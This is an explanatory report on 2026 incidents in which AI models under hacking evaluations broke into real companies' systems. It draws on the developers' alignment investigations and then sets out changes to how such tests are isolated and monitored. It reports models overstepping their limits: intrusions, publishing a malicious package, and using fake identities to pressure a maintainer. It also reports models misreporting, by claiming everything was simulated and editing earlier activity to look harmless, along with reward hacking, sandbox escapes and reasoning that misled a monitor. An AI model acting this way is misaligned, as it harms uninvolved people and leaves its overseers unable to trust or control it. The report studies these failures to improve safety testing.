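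Such a system could be useful if a model from one country broke into computers in the other. The victim's government might mistake the intrusion for a deliberate attack, and a quick message explaining that a test had gone wrong could prevent retaliation. However, a government can pass on only what it knows, and if the system relied on developers to report incidents, Washington might have heard nothing about Gemini until the Journal called Google. The two governments would also have to agree on what counts as "potentially serious", and three intrusions without reported damage would be hard to classify.

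It is unclear what became of the proposal. Bessent described an aim, and coverage of the Gemini case mentions no agreement, no definition of a reportable incident and no deadline for disclosing one.

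## Were the models at fault? Evidence from September to November 2026

Google's claim that Gemini "acted appropriately" is easiest to accept if the intrusions were operator error, meaning that Irregular left a connection open, the developers failed to check it, and the models attacked as instructed. The claim is also defensible if Gemini made a reasonable mistake about where it was. It is much harder to defend if Gemini was reckless and attacked without checking, despite having good reason to suspect its targets were real.

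More than one of these explanations can be true of the same intrusion. Constantin favours operator error, arguing that a model that behaves aggressively in what it takes to be an exercise is doing what the exercise requires. This explains how the models came to attack real companies, but not why some stopped and others carried on. The best evidence on why they differed comes from experiments that Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in September and October.

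### Did Gemini act appropriately?

The main point in Gemini's favour is that, by Google's account, it withdrew from all three companies without being told to. Google didn't learn of the intrusions until about two months later, so nobody could have told it to. Gemini had also been instructed to break into a company, and at least one of its victims had the same name as the intended target.

But Gemini stopped only after it had gained access. Human testers are expected to check whether a system is in scope before trying passwords on it, and nothing published shows that Gemini did this. The two companies whose credentials it found in a public repository may not have shared the target's name. If they didn't, Gemini had less reason to think they were part of the test.

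Three stops are also too few to show that Gemini stops reliably. A model that stopped in only 37% of such cases would still stop all three times about 5% of the time. Because Google has not published the transcripts, outsiders can't tell whether Gemini stopped at the first sign that a company was real or ignored several signs first. "Appropriately" may fairly describe Gemini's last action at each company, but there is no public evidence that it describes the earlier ones.

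### Anthropic changes its mind

In July, Anthropic defended its own models in much the same way. It judged the three cases it then knew about "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a model through a test). The models had been told that they had no internet access, so they believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they found were simulated. Anthropic's internal research model, the newest of the three, had stopped by itself. The company thought this was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warned that three isolated cases were not a controlled comparison.

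Six weeks later, Anthropic withdrew much of that defence in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now saw two kinds of misalignment in the transcripts. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively in ways that justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when this could cause harm.

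Anthropic kept its operator-error explanation and still called the configuration error the immediate cause. It found no sign that the models had pursued goals of their own or tried to hide what they did. It regarded the behaviour as a more serious form of problems it had already seen in Claude. However, it no longer treated a model's statement that everything was simulated as good evidence of an honest mistake.

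The researchers studied three of the four cases in depth and the January one only briefly. They read the models' written reasoning and interrupted copies of the runs to ask questions. They also restarted a model from a chosen point in its transcript, often after editing what it had seen, to see whether it would act differently. In the longer of these replays, another Claude model made up the outside systems' responses.

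Each method has weaknesses. Models may not write down everything that influences them, and their answers changed with the wording of the questions. A replay starts partway through an attack, which may encourage the model to continue. Other AI models graded most of the results, so Anthropic is more confident in differences between conditions than in any single percentage.

### Mythos 5 and the signs that its targets were real

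Anthropic was most worried by Mythos 5, the model that had published a malicious package on PyPI. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model each command's output from that run, one at a time and without context, and the copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such signs in only three places, about 1% of its actions. It could therefore tell real systems from simulated ones, but mostly failed to do so while working on the task.

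The model also grew more certain as the run went on. When researchers interrupted it shortly after it decided to publish the package, it said in up to 88% of its answers that it might be affecting real systems. By the time it published the package, it almost never said this, although it had spent most of the time in between dealing with real email and phone services.

In some answers, Mythos 5 acknowledged a chance of real harm, such as 10%. When researchers then asked why it was going ahead, it took back the admission in 56% of cases and said that everything was certainly simulated. It stopped or did less in only 7%. This is hard to explain as an honest mistake, because the question gave it no new evidence about whether it was in a simulation.

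The replays support the same conclusion. Just before the model committed to its plan, researchers added technical details showing that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted against outside systems about 45% of the time with or without those details. It abandoned its original route to PyPI only when the output included an explicit statement that the server was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

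Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words to check whether Mythos 5 represented the internet as real. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model called its surroundings simulated, the translation indicated that they were real. But these translations can include made-up details, and Anthropic considers the result inconclusive by itself.

### The other Claude models

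The internal research model had at least tested whether the internet was real before wrongly deciding that it was a replica. During the run, it judged 31% of the evidence from that stage to be signs of a real system, while a fresh copy of the model judged 66% to be. The error was not a fluke, because the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time when researchers replayed this stage.

The model's later decision to stop, the July report's most encouraging example, turned out to be weak evidence because it may have been a fluke. Researchers restarted the model from the point where it had recognised a real company and let it take up to ten more actions. It backed off in only 5.5% of replays. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time and within 500 about 94% of the time. But if a model that carries on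 once is likely to carry on again, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. When asked during the attack, it said 89% of the time that its target was a real company, but it also said 75% of the time that it was authorised to be there. It generally assumed the company had agreed to take part in the exercise. When researchers asked who had given permission and whether this covered a real company's live system, it admitted every time that it had no permission. It could have considered this before attacking, but it raised the question unprompted in only 1.5% of replays.

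Mistaken identity can therefore mean either treating a real company as fake or treating it as real but assuming that it has consented. Evidence that the company was real can correct only the first mistake. The replays of Opus 4.7 support this.

| Model | What researchers changed | What happened in the replays |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Reminded it of the scope in the latest message | Stopped at once in 90% |
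| Mythos 5 | Gave the same reminder three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% |
| Internal research model | Replaced the real company's name with a fictional one | Never backed off, compared with 5.5% before the change |
| Internal research model | Allowed it to end an impossible task without penalty | Gave up every time, within four turns of finding its target gone |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the domain belonged to a years-old business | Acted against the company in 67%, compared with 69% before the change |
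| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice on the company's system forbidding access | Acted against it in 23%, almost always only by reading |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a note from the operator forbidding access | Never acted against it |

Several of these results also support the operator-error explanation. A working way to give up would probably have kept the research model away from its target's neighbours, and a clear ban would probably have stopped Opus 4.7. The testers could easily have written these instructions, and neither model needed better values to avoid its intrusion. The result for Mythos 5 is less reassuring because the reminder's effect faded so quickly. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which a model's recent actions outweigh an earlier instruction.

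### How training contributed

Anthropic also built simulated hacking tests that could not be solved within the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of runs. The rate was 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. These two took such actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so it is hard to know what they would do on the real internet. The AI model running the tests also tried to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised all three figures.

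Mythos 5 may have done so badly partly because of a decision Anthropic made before releasing it. The company had trained two versions, one of them with early exercises designed to teach respect for boundaries, such as giving the model an impossible task and rewarding it for accepting failure. Anthropic released the other version, which employees found much more usable, even though it had scored slightly worse on alignment tests. Anthropic now considers dropping the exercises a mistake and thinks it probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

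A developer is therefore partly responsible for its model's recklessness. Irregular was responsible for the open connection, but Anthropic chose how to train the model that misused it. Adkins attributed Gemini's restraint to training. If that is right, Google would also be responsible for whatever in Gemini's training led it to try the passwords.

### A British test with the internet switched on

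One of the best excuses for the models' behaviour, that they were falsely told the network was sealed, doesn't apply to AISI's own incident in July, because its testers had deliberately allowed internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models. In ten of them, models took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Nine of the ten were among Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%), and the other was one of 35 runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

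In the worst run, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. After someone publicly challenged the proposal, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Another difference from the Irregular cases was that one model left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, and later models reused its accounts.

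The testers had made mistakes here as well. In a number of runs, faulty instructions made the task seem solvable only by going beyond its intended scope. The testers also had not told Mythos 5 to leave outsiders alone. But the model also went beyond that scope in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task properly, so the faulty instructions can't fully explain its behavior.

When AISI published the report in August, it could not say how far the model had believed it was in a fictional scenario. By October, opinions were firmer. In *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, Arghire (2026) summarised the model's conduct as "severe overreach and dishonesty". Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) on October 23, the same day a study by AISI's researchers appeared.

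### Telling Mythos 5 that its target was real

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested the mistaken-identity explanation directly. If Mythos 5 attacked the maintainer because it thought the maintainer was simulated, correcting that belief should have reduced the attacks.

A model can take in only so much text, so during long runs the test software periodically replaces the history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code and inserted up to 16 statements or clues that the maintainer was a real person, unconnected with the test, and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with another program simulating the internet. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was in scope.

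With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16, it continued attacking, or preparing to attack, in all 25 replays. When the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", that fell to three in 25. As with Opus 4.7, a prohibition was far more effective than facts about the target.

The reasons Mythos 5 gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often poor. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file of instructions for Claude in the project, but many human programmers keep such a file because they use Claude to write code. It sometimes argued that the date, 2026, showed the world was synthetic. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, and all of them supported the conclusion that let the model carry on, whereas random errors would sometimes have supported the opposite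 one.

This greatly weakens the mistaken-identity explanation for Mythos 5. The model often wrote that its target was fake, but it attacked just as readily when it had been told the target was real and could say so when asked. Its stated belief seems more like a result of its decision to attack than the reason for it.

The replays have two limitations. First, each one started in the middle of an attack, after Mythos 5 had already done a lot to prepare it, and Anthropic's experiments show that a model's recent actions can strongly influence what it does next. That may also explain why a single blunt sentence worked in Anthropic's replays when 16 additions failed in AISI's. Anthropic put its sentence in the latest output, before the model had committed to its plan, whereas AISI put its additions in a summary of events just as the model was about to strike. Second, the replays were simulations,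 and some models notice that. The researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study for that reason, but they found relatively little sign of the problem in Mythos 5.

Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also frequently continued the attack in circumstances where, if asked, they said it would harm a real person. Of the seven models compared, only Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. The results depended partly on the question. When researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap between words and actions in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

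### Does any of this apply to Gemini?

AISI's researchers replayed only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, whose behavior varied too widely to indicate how Gemini would behave. In a second experiment, with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The rate was 8% or less for the other six models, and zero for two of them.

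Gemini also had a better excuse in at least one case, because the name of the company it attacked matched the name in its instructions. That was a sensible reason to think it had found its target. Mythos 5 had no such reason to pick the maintainer, whose project it found by searching GitHub for something that fitted the theme of its exercise. It then treated that fit as evidence that the project was part of the exercise.

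The most important difference is how the attacks ended. Mythos 5 kept generating reasons to continue, while Gemini, according to Google, stopped once it recognised that each company was real. If Google's account is accurate, Gemini's behaviour depended on whether it identified its target as real, as the mistaken-identity explanation predicts.

But Anthropic could have described its research model in almost the same words in July, before it found that the model rarely stopped in replays. Anthropic also took its models' stated beliefs at face value at first, until experiments showed that some of them mattered little. Google has published no such experiments. Its explanation of "mistaken identity" may be correct, but it is based on the kind of evidence that Anthropic has since decided is not enough.

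Järviniemi and colleagues cite Google's case, alongside those at the other developers, as further evidence that attacks on real targets are a problem across the industry. The cases had similar outcomes but not necessarily the same cause, since a model can get into a third party's database either because it trusts a false instruction or because it ignores the fact that the target is real.

### METR's review

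The investigation by METR, an independent evaluator, would be the most useful outside check on Anthropic's conclusions. An agreement announced in September lets METR examine all four of Anthropic's cases, including transcripts from outside the period when they happened, and interview employees, who are free to share confidential information. The first term was eight weeks, with an option to extend. If that term began when Anthropic announced the agreement, it ended in early November.

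AISI is also giving METR its transcripts and other access for a separate review of the British incident. No findings from either review are public. Until METR publishes, the detailed case against the Claude models in Irregular's tests comes almost entirely from Anthropic, the company that made them. Anthropic would have benefited from a milder verdict than the one it reached, which makes its work somewhat more credible. AISI's study offers outside support for Anthropic's findings, but it covers a different incident, and the two groups shared their findings as they worked.

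Neither review covers Gemini's intrusions.

### Why the cases cannot rank the four developers' models

Seven known cases are too few to show that Gemini is safer than Claude. Gemini stopped in all three of its cases and Anthropic's models stopped in only one of their four, but if the four stops had fallen at random among the seven cases, Gemini would have had three of them about 11% of the time. The calculation also assumes that Google's account is accurate, and it leaves out OpenAI and Meta.

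The cases are also a biased sample, because they include only runs in which a model got in. A more careful model might find a company's login page, suspect that the company was real, and leave without trying a password. That would be better conduct than anything credited to Gemini, but nobody would have announced it because there would have been no intrusion.

Controlled tests can give very different results for the same model. Opus 5 took a severely harmful action in 31% of Anthropic's simulated runs, but tried to deliver malicious code in only 1% of AISI's. These figures don't contradict each other, because the two groups counted different things and set up different scenarios, but they show why comparing different developers' figures would be misleading. Newer models are also more likely to treat a scenario as a possible alignment test, so a low score may mean that the model detected the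 test. One can say with some confidence that Mythos 5 did worst of the models tested in both groups' simulated hacking tests.

### What would settle the question for Gemini

The transcripts should show what Gemini's instructions said about the internet and about scope, what it wrote before it tried each password, and how many actions it took after the first strong sign that a company was real before deciding to leave. Google's account would be much more convincing if Gemini left within a few actions of that sign. If it explained away several signs first, the case would look more like those of the Claude models.

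Google may have good reason not to publish the transcripts, which could identify the victims and include their credentials. Anthropic has released only the Mythos 5 transcript, lightly redacted, and withheld the others to protect the organisations involved. But Google could let an outside evaluator read the originals, as Anthropic and AISI have done.

It would take replays to find out how reliable Gemini's restraint is. One set should start just before each login, with added evidence that the company is real. If Gemini then stops trying to get in, the original intrusion was probably a case of mistaken identity. If it carries on, recklessness is the better explanation. Replays that state the scope explicitly would show how much the testers' instructions contributed to the intrusions.

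Another set of replays should start from the moments when Gemini recognised the real companies. If Gemini stopped in all 25 of 25 replays, a true stopping rate below about 89% would be unlikely, which is much stronger evidence than three out of three. Researchers could then test other developers' models from the same points, and test Gemini from the equivalent points in Claude's transcripts. Anthropic has already run this kind of test on nine of its own models. Six of the nine never backed off when started from the point in the research model's transcript where that model had recognised a real company and stopped.

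## August to December 2026: changes to how hacking tests are run

Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) paused their riskiest hacking tests after the summer's incidents and have described what they changed before resuming. Less is known about changes at the other companies.

### What each party says it changed

Anthropic acknowledged on August 31, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had spent the spring tightening its own security, for example by making its computing clusters block outgoing traffic by default, but had overlooked tests, especially those run by outside firms. Anthropic has now asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a list of practices, which it says it also follows. It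 describes no outside check on whether its partners comply.

Irregular switched off the affected scenario and reviewed its logs. It is having people check more of what models do during tests and setting up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. Irregular also wants companies to agree in advance on how to share transcripts after an incident. That could save time when the evaluator has the records and the developer has to work out what its model did.

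In its September statement, Google said only that it had worked with Irregular on changes to the firm's testing. Those changes would not protect outsiders from tests that Google runs itself or gives to other firms. In the August statements quoted by the press, Meta blamed Irregular's setup and mentioned no changes at Meta.

OpenAI is revising how its high-risk tests handle scope, isolation, credentials, monitoring, stop conditions and escalation, according to Collab365's *OpenAI tightens controls after third-party cyber evaluation incidents*. These are the right subjects, but readers can't tell from the list how strict the new rules are.

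AISI promised three changes in August: tighter controls on internet access, monitoring of tests as they run, and a reassessment of how it designs them. On October 1, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made all three changes and could resume most of its testing that week. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cybersecurity agency, supported the work. AISI described the work as a first phase, with more to do.

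### Sealing the network

Under Anthropic's practices, a hacking test has no internet access by default. The test environment may connect only to the API, which the test software uses to exchange text with the model. The API keys stay outside the environment, so a model can't take one and use it to start more copies of itself.

According to its chief executive, Irregular left out the isolation controls, so the connection stayed open. If the network blocks connections by default, a similar omission leaves the model without a connection it was supposed to have. The testers soon notice, and no outsider is harmed.

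Anthropic also wants partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation. A basic check is to have each machine in the environment try to look up a public domain and contact an outside server by its IP address. If either attempt succeeds, the test doesn't start. A script could repeat this before every run, which would be worthwhile at a firm like Irregular that varies its settings between simulations.

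It might have missed the way out that Claude Mythos 5 took, which required credentials from inside the test. Anthropic's practices address such cases by having the model under test look for a way out beforehand. The model first examines the configuration for weaknesses and then tries to escape, under close supervision and with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. Partners should do this without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox, so that a model that escapes only reaches another sealed environment.

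Anthropic recommends doing this at length, because an evaluation may consist of hundreds or thousands of runs. Suppose a model finds a particular gap in one run out of 500 on average. Ten trial runs would have only a 2% chance of revealing the gap, but an evaluation of 2,000 runs would have about a 98% chance of a model getting through it at least once.

AISI can't cut every test off from the internet, because some tests need it. It is building what it calls fine-grained network controls into its simulated networks, and says it already had them in all its other evaluations. Such controls often block every destination that isn't on an approved list. A list like that would have kept Gemini out of the three companies' systems. Even if it had included the public repository where Gemini found two sets of credentials, Gemini couldn't have reached the login pages to use them.

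A list of approved destinations does not stop a model from doing damage at one of them. In AISI's July incident, Mythos 5 proposed its malicious change on GitHub, where models may legitimately go to download tools. Testers therefore also need to restrict what a model can do at approved destinations, for instance by allowing downloads but not logins or uploads. A safer option is to copy the tools it needs to a server inside the test environment. If Mythos 5 had used a local copy of PyPI in Irregular's test, it could not have published a package that strangers would install.

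### Telling the model its limits

Under Anthropic's practices, every set of instructions should now name the targets, the permitted actions and the network boundaries. It should also phrase the boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), not as claims about the test ("You do not have internet access").

If testers mistakenly tell a model that there is no internet, it has a reason to conclude that any internet it finds is fake, but an instruction to stay off the internet still makes sense if the connection turns out to be open. AISI had not told its models to leave outsiders alone. It said it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction.

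The replay experiments suggest that instructions work but can lose their effect. A reminder of the scope stopped Mythos 5 much less often when the reminder came a few turns earlier. A run can last hundreds of turns, so an evaluator should probably repeat the scope throughout, perhaps by having the test software add it to the output of the model's commands.

Anthropic also asks partners to confirm that each challenge has a solution, and AISI has added checks that models can solve its tasks by the intended route. Several intrusions happened after models got stuck, and these measures address that problem. But two of Anthropic's models lost their targets partway through a run, which no check at the start would have caught. Testers also need to monitor whether the target is still working and give the model a reliable way to quit.

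### Stopping a run in progress

Anthropic used to monitor some high-risk tests live, but for most tests it only had software review a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since built a classifier that looks for a model aggressively probing its environment, trying to escape or unexpectedly getting internet access. When it detects one of these, it blocks the command before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

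Blocking the command first matters because a model can do a lot before people respond. At one action a minute, Opus 4.7 would have taken 45 minutes to find the real company and copy its list of users. AISI's response in July took about an hour, which was fast for an organisation but would have been too slow to prevent the list from being copied.

Outside evaluators must monitor a model's written reasoning, actions and network traffic, using a monitor that has been given the scope of the exercise. The scope helps the monitor distinguish attacks on the wrong target from those the test requires. Including the model's reasoning adds risk because it can mislead the monitor, as Mythos 5's did. It therefore makes sense to combine an AI monitor with a simple rule that ends the run on any connection to an unapproved address, since that rule doesn't depend on the model's reasoning.

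Anthropic also searched transcripts from its recent internal tests of unreleased models. In tests that used its sandbox software, it found no case of a model breaking out of the sandbox to reach something outside. It did find various misconfigurations that models had used, so setup errors were not limited to Irregular, but none of these errors led to a break-in elsewhere.

### Names that nobody else can register

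Irregular's remedy for the name collision is to check made-up names again before each run, which is better than checking once. Suppose an evaluator confirms in January that nobody owns the domain of its fictional haulage company, Harrowmere Freight, and a real firm registers it in March. A test in April would then target that firm. The risk grows with the number of names. If an evaluator uses 100 names and each has a 1% chance of being registered by someone else within a year, there is a 63% chance that at least one will be.

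Even a check made on the day of a run can go out of date, because the run can last more than a day. A name that passes the check is also available for the model to register, as Mythos 5 did on PyPI.

Evaluators can avoid this by using names that nobody can register. In 1999, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards, set aside the endings .example, .test and .invalid for documentation and testing. A lookup of harrowmere.test on the public internet should never find anything. There are similar reserved blocks of numerical addresses, and using one might have protected the strangers whose computers Anthropic's research model attacked because their addresses were close to its target's.

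Using addresses that end in .test makes a test less realistic, since no real company has a website with that ending. This matters little when testing hacking ability, because the instructions may already tell the model that it is in a simulation, as they did for Claude. But if the test is meant to show how a model behaves when it thinks its actions are real, an obviously fake address could invalidate the result.

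Two alternatives look more natural. One is .internal, which ICANN, the body that coordinates the domain name system, reserved for private networks in 2024. Real companies use such names for their own servers, so it would suit a scenario about a malicious employee. The other is an ordinary domain that the evaluator buys and keeps. Any visit from the test environment to the real domain would also alert the evaluator that the network was open.

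| Method | Can a stranger take the name later? | Does it look real? | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check once that nobody uses the name | Yes | Yes | The check goes out of date |
| Check again before each run | Yes, even during the run | Yes | The model may register the name itself |
| Buy the domain | Not while the evaluator renews it | Yes | Strangers may own similar names or other endings |
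| Use .internal | No | Yes, for a company's internal systems | Unconvincing for a public website |
| Use .example or .test | No | No | The model can tell that the company is fictional |

None of these methods protects a real company called Harrowmere that uses a different domain, because a model with internet access could still find it by searching for the name. Evaluators would also need to reserve the names of any packages their scenarios mention, or use a local copy of the package registry.

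### Should hacking tests have internet access?

Irregular and AISI have both justified internet access by saying that tests need to be realistic. The concern is that a sealed test will make a model look less dangerous than it is. The developer might then release it with safeguards that are too weak, which could harm many more outsiders than any test would.

One argument against online tests is that the people they put at risk never agreed to take part. AISI acknowledges that in several of its July cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow", and that the outcome depended on people's vigilance. A busier maintainer might have accepted Mythos 5's malicious change.

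Internet access can also make results less valid, as when OpenAI's models took the answers to their test from Hugging Face. When Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with poor security, its success didn't show whether it could solve the intended challenge. An evaluator who wants realism has to ask whether internet access makes the task more like a real attack or just lets the model avoid the task.

How much a test loses without internet access depends on the scenario. Irregular's malicious-employee scenario mostly involves internal systems, so a sealed version with the usual hacking tools already installed would probably lose little. Testing whether a model can research a company's staff or plant a malicious package requires something that resembles the internet. An imitation would take a lot of work to build and be less convincing, but these attacks are also the most dangerous to try on the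 real internet.

AISI's compromise is to stop granting internet access by default and to require a justification each time. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and, by its own account, was too slow to revisit that judgement as models improved. Under Anthropic's condition, before a test of an unreleased model uses the internet, the company and the evaluator must determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope.

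Anthropic's condition protects outsiders better because a good reason for needing internet access doesn't make that access safe. But the condition is hard to meet. A monitor that caught 95% of out-of-scope actions would still have missed about one of the 19 that AISI counted in July, and one may be enough to harm somebody. This suggests that tests of the most capable models should be sealed in all but a few cases, even if that makes them somewhat less realistic.

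### Preparing for stronger models

Irregular believes that better use of existing safeguards would prevent most incidents of this kind today, but might not once models are stronger. OpenAI's models had already broken out of a sealed sandbox in July. In response, Anthropic moved its high-risk internal hacking tests to stronger isolation. It is also having unreleased models attack the software that separates a simulated machine from the real computer underneath, so it can fix the weaknesses they find.

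Containment doesn't address why a model goes out of scope. Anthropic suspects the cause is partly flawed training exercises, in which cheating can earn the reward or is the only way to succeed. To test this, researchers trained a model on 80 such exercises taken from real training. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other companies' systems. The same model misbehaved less before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models also misbehaved less. This shows that cheating in training can produce such behaviour, though not that it caused the behaviour in Irregular's tests.

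Anthropic had begun to repair its exercises before it knew about the intrusions. In April, it froze changes to them for about a month and flagged more than 10% as faulty. Some faulty exercises remained because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings, and the company is now making warnings harder to dismiss. It also paused higher-risk training for several weeks after the incidents and added a version of its new classifier. It had to modify the classifier for training because a model that loses reward whenever a monitor catches it may learn to avoid the monitor instead of staying in scope.

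### Three events at Epoch AI in October

Tests were still affecting outside organizations in the autumn. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 in which AI agents probed the research group's website and impersonated staff. The agents accessed no private data. The events took place during an alignment evaluation, which examines whether a model behaves as intended, and involved another evaluator, Trajectory Labs.

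By October, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and AISI had all acknowledged attacks on outsiders during tests, and Anthropic had published its practices for evaluators. Even so, agents in a third party's test acted against a real organisation three times. Evidently, not every evaluation followed the basic rule that a test must not reach people who haven't agreed to it.

It is less clear that anyone broke the new rules. Anthropic's practices apply to partners running hacking-related evaluations, and AISI had paused hacking tests. An alignment evaluation could fall outside such rules even if its agents have the same skills and internet access. Anthropic has said it plans to extend its guidance beyond evaluations. Still, a rule based on what the agent can reach would be safer than one based on what the test is called.

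Live monitoring should be easier in many alignment tests, because when the task involves no hacking, any attempt to exploit a website is a reason to stop the run.

### The search for a common standard

Irregular's promised white paper, which is also meant to cover internet access, still had no announced publication date on November 3. It could be influential because Irregular tests models for several leading developers, but those developers and their other evaluators would be free to ignore it.

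The British government's work was also at an early stage in the autumn. On September 22, the prime minister committed the country to working towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI systems securely. On October 12, AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), in which it offered to help the industry establish best practice that could later inform formal technical standards. AISI said it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

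Voluntary guidance does not always prevent failures. AISI already had sandboxing guidelines, which recommend fitting the sandbox to the design of the test, but its own July test still went wrong.

Anthropic's list comes closest to an enforceable standard, since the company can withhold its unreleased models from an evaluator that doesn't follow it. Its requirements may also spread to other developers' tests, because an evaluator that has built a sealed environment and a live monitor for one client has good reason to use them for the others, just as Irregular reused its scenarios. But unless the other developers ask for the same protection, an evaluator short of time could still run their tests under looser rules.
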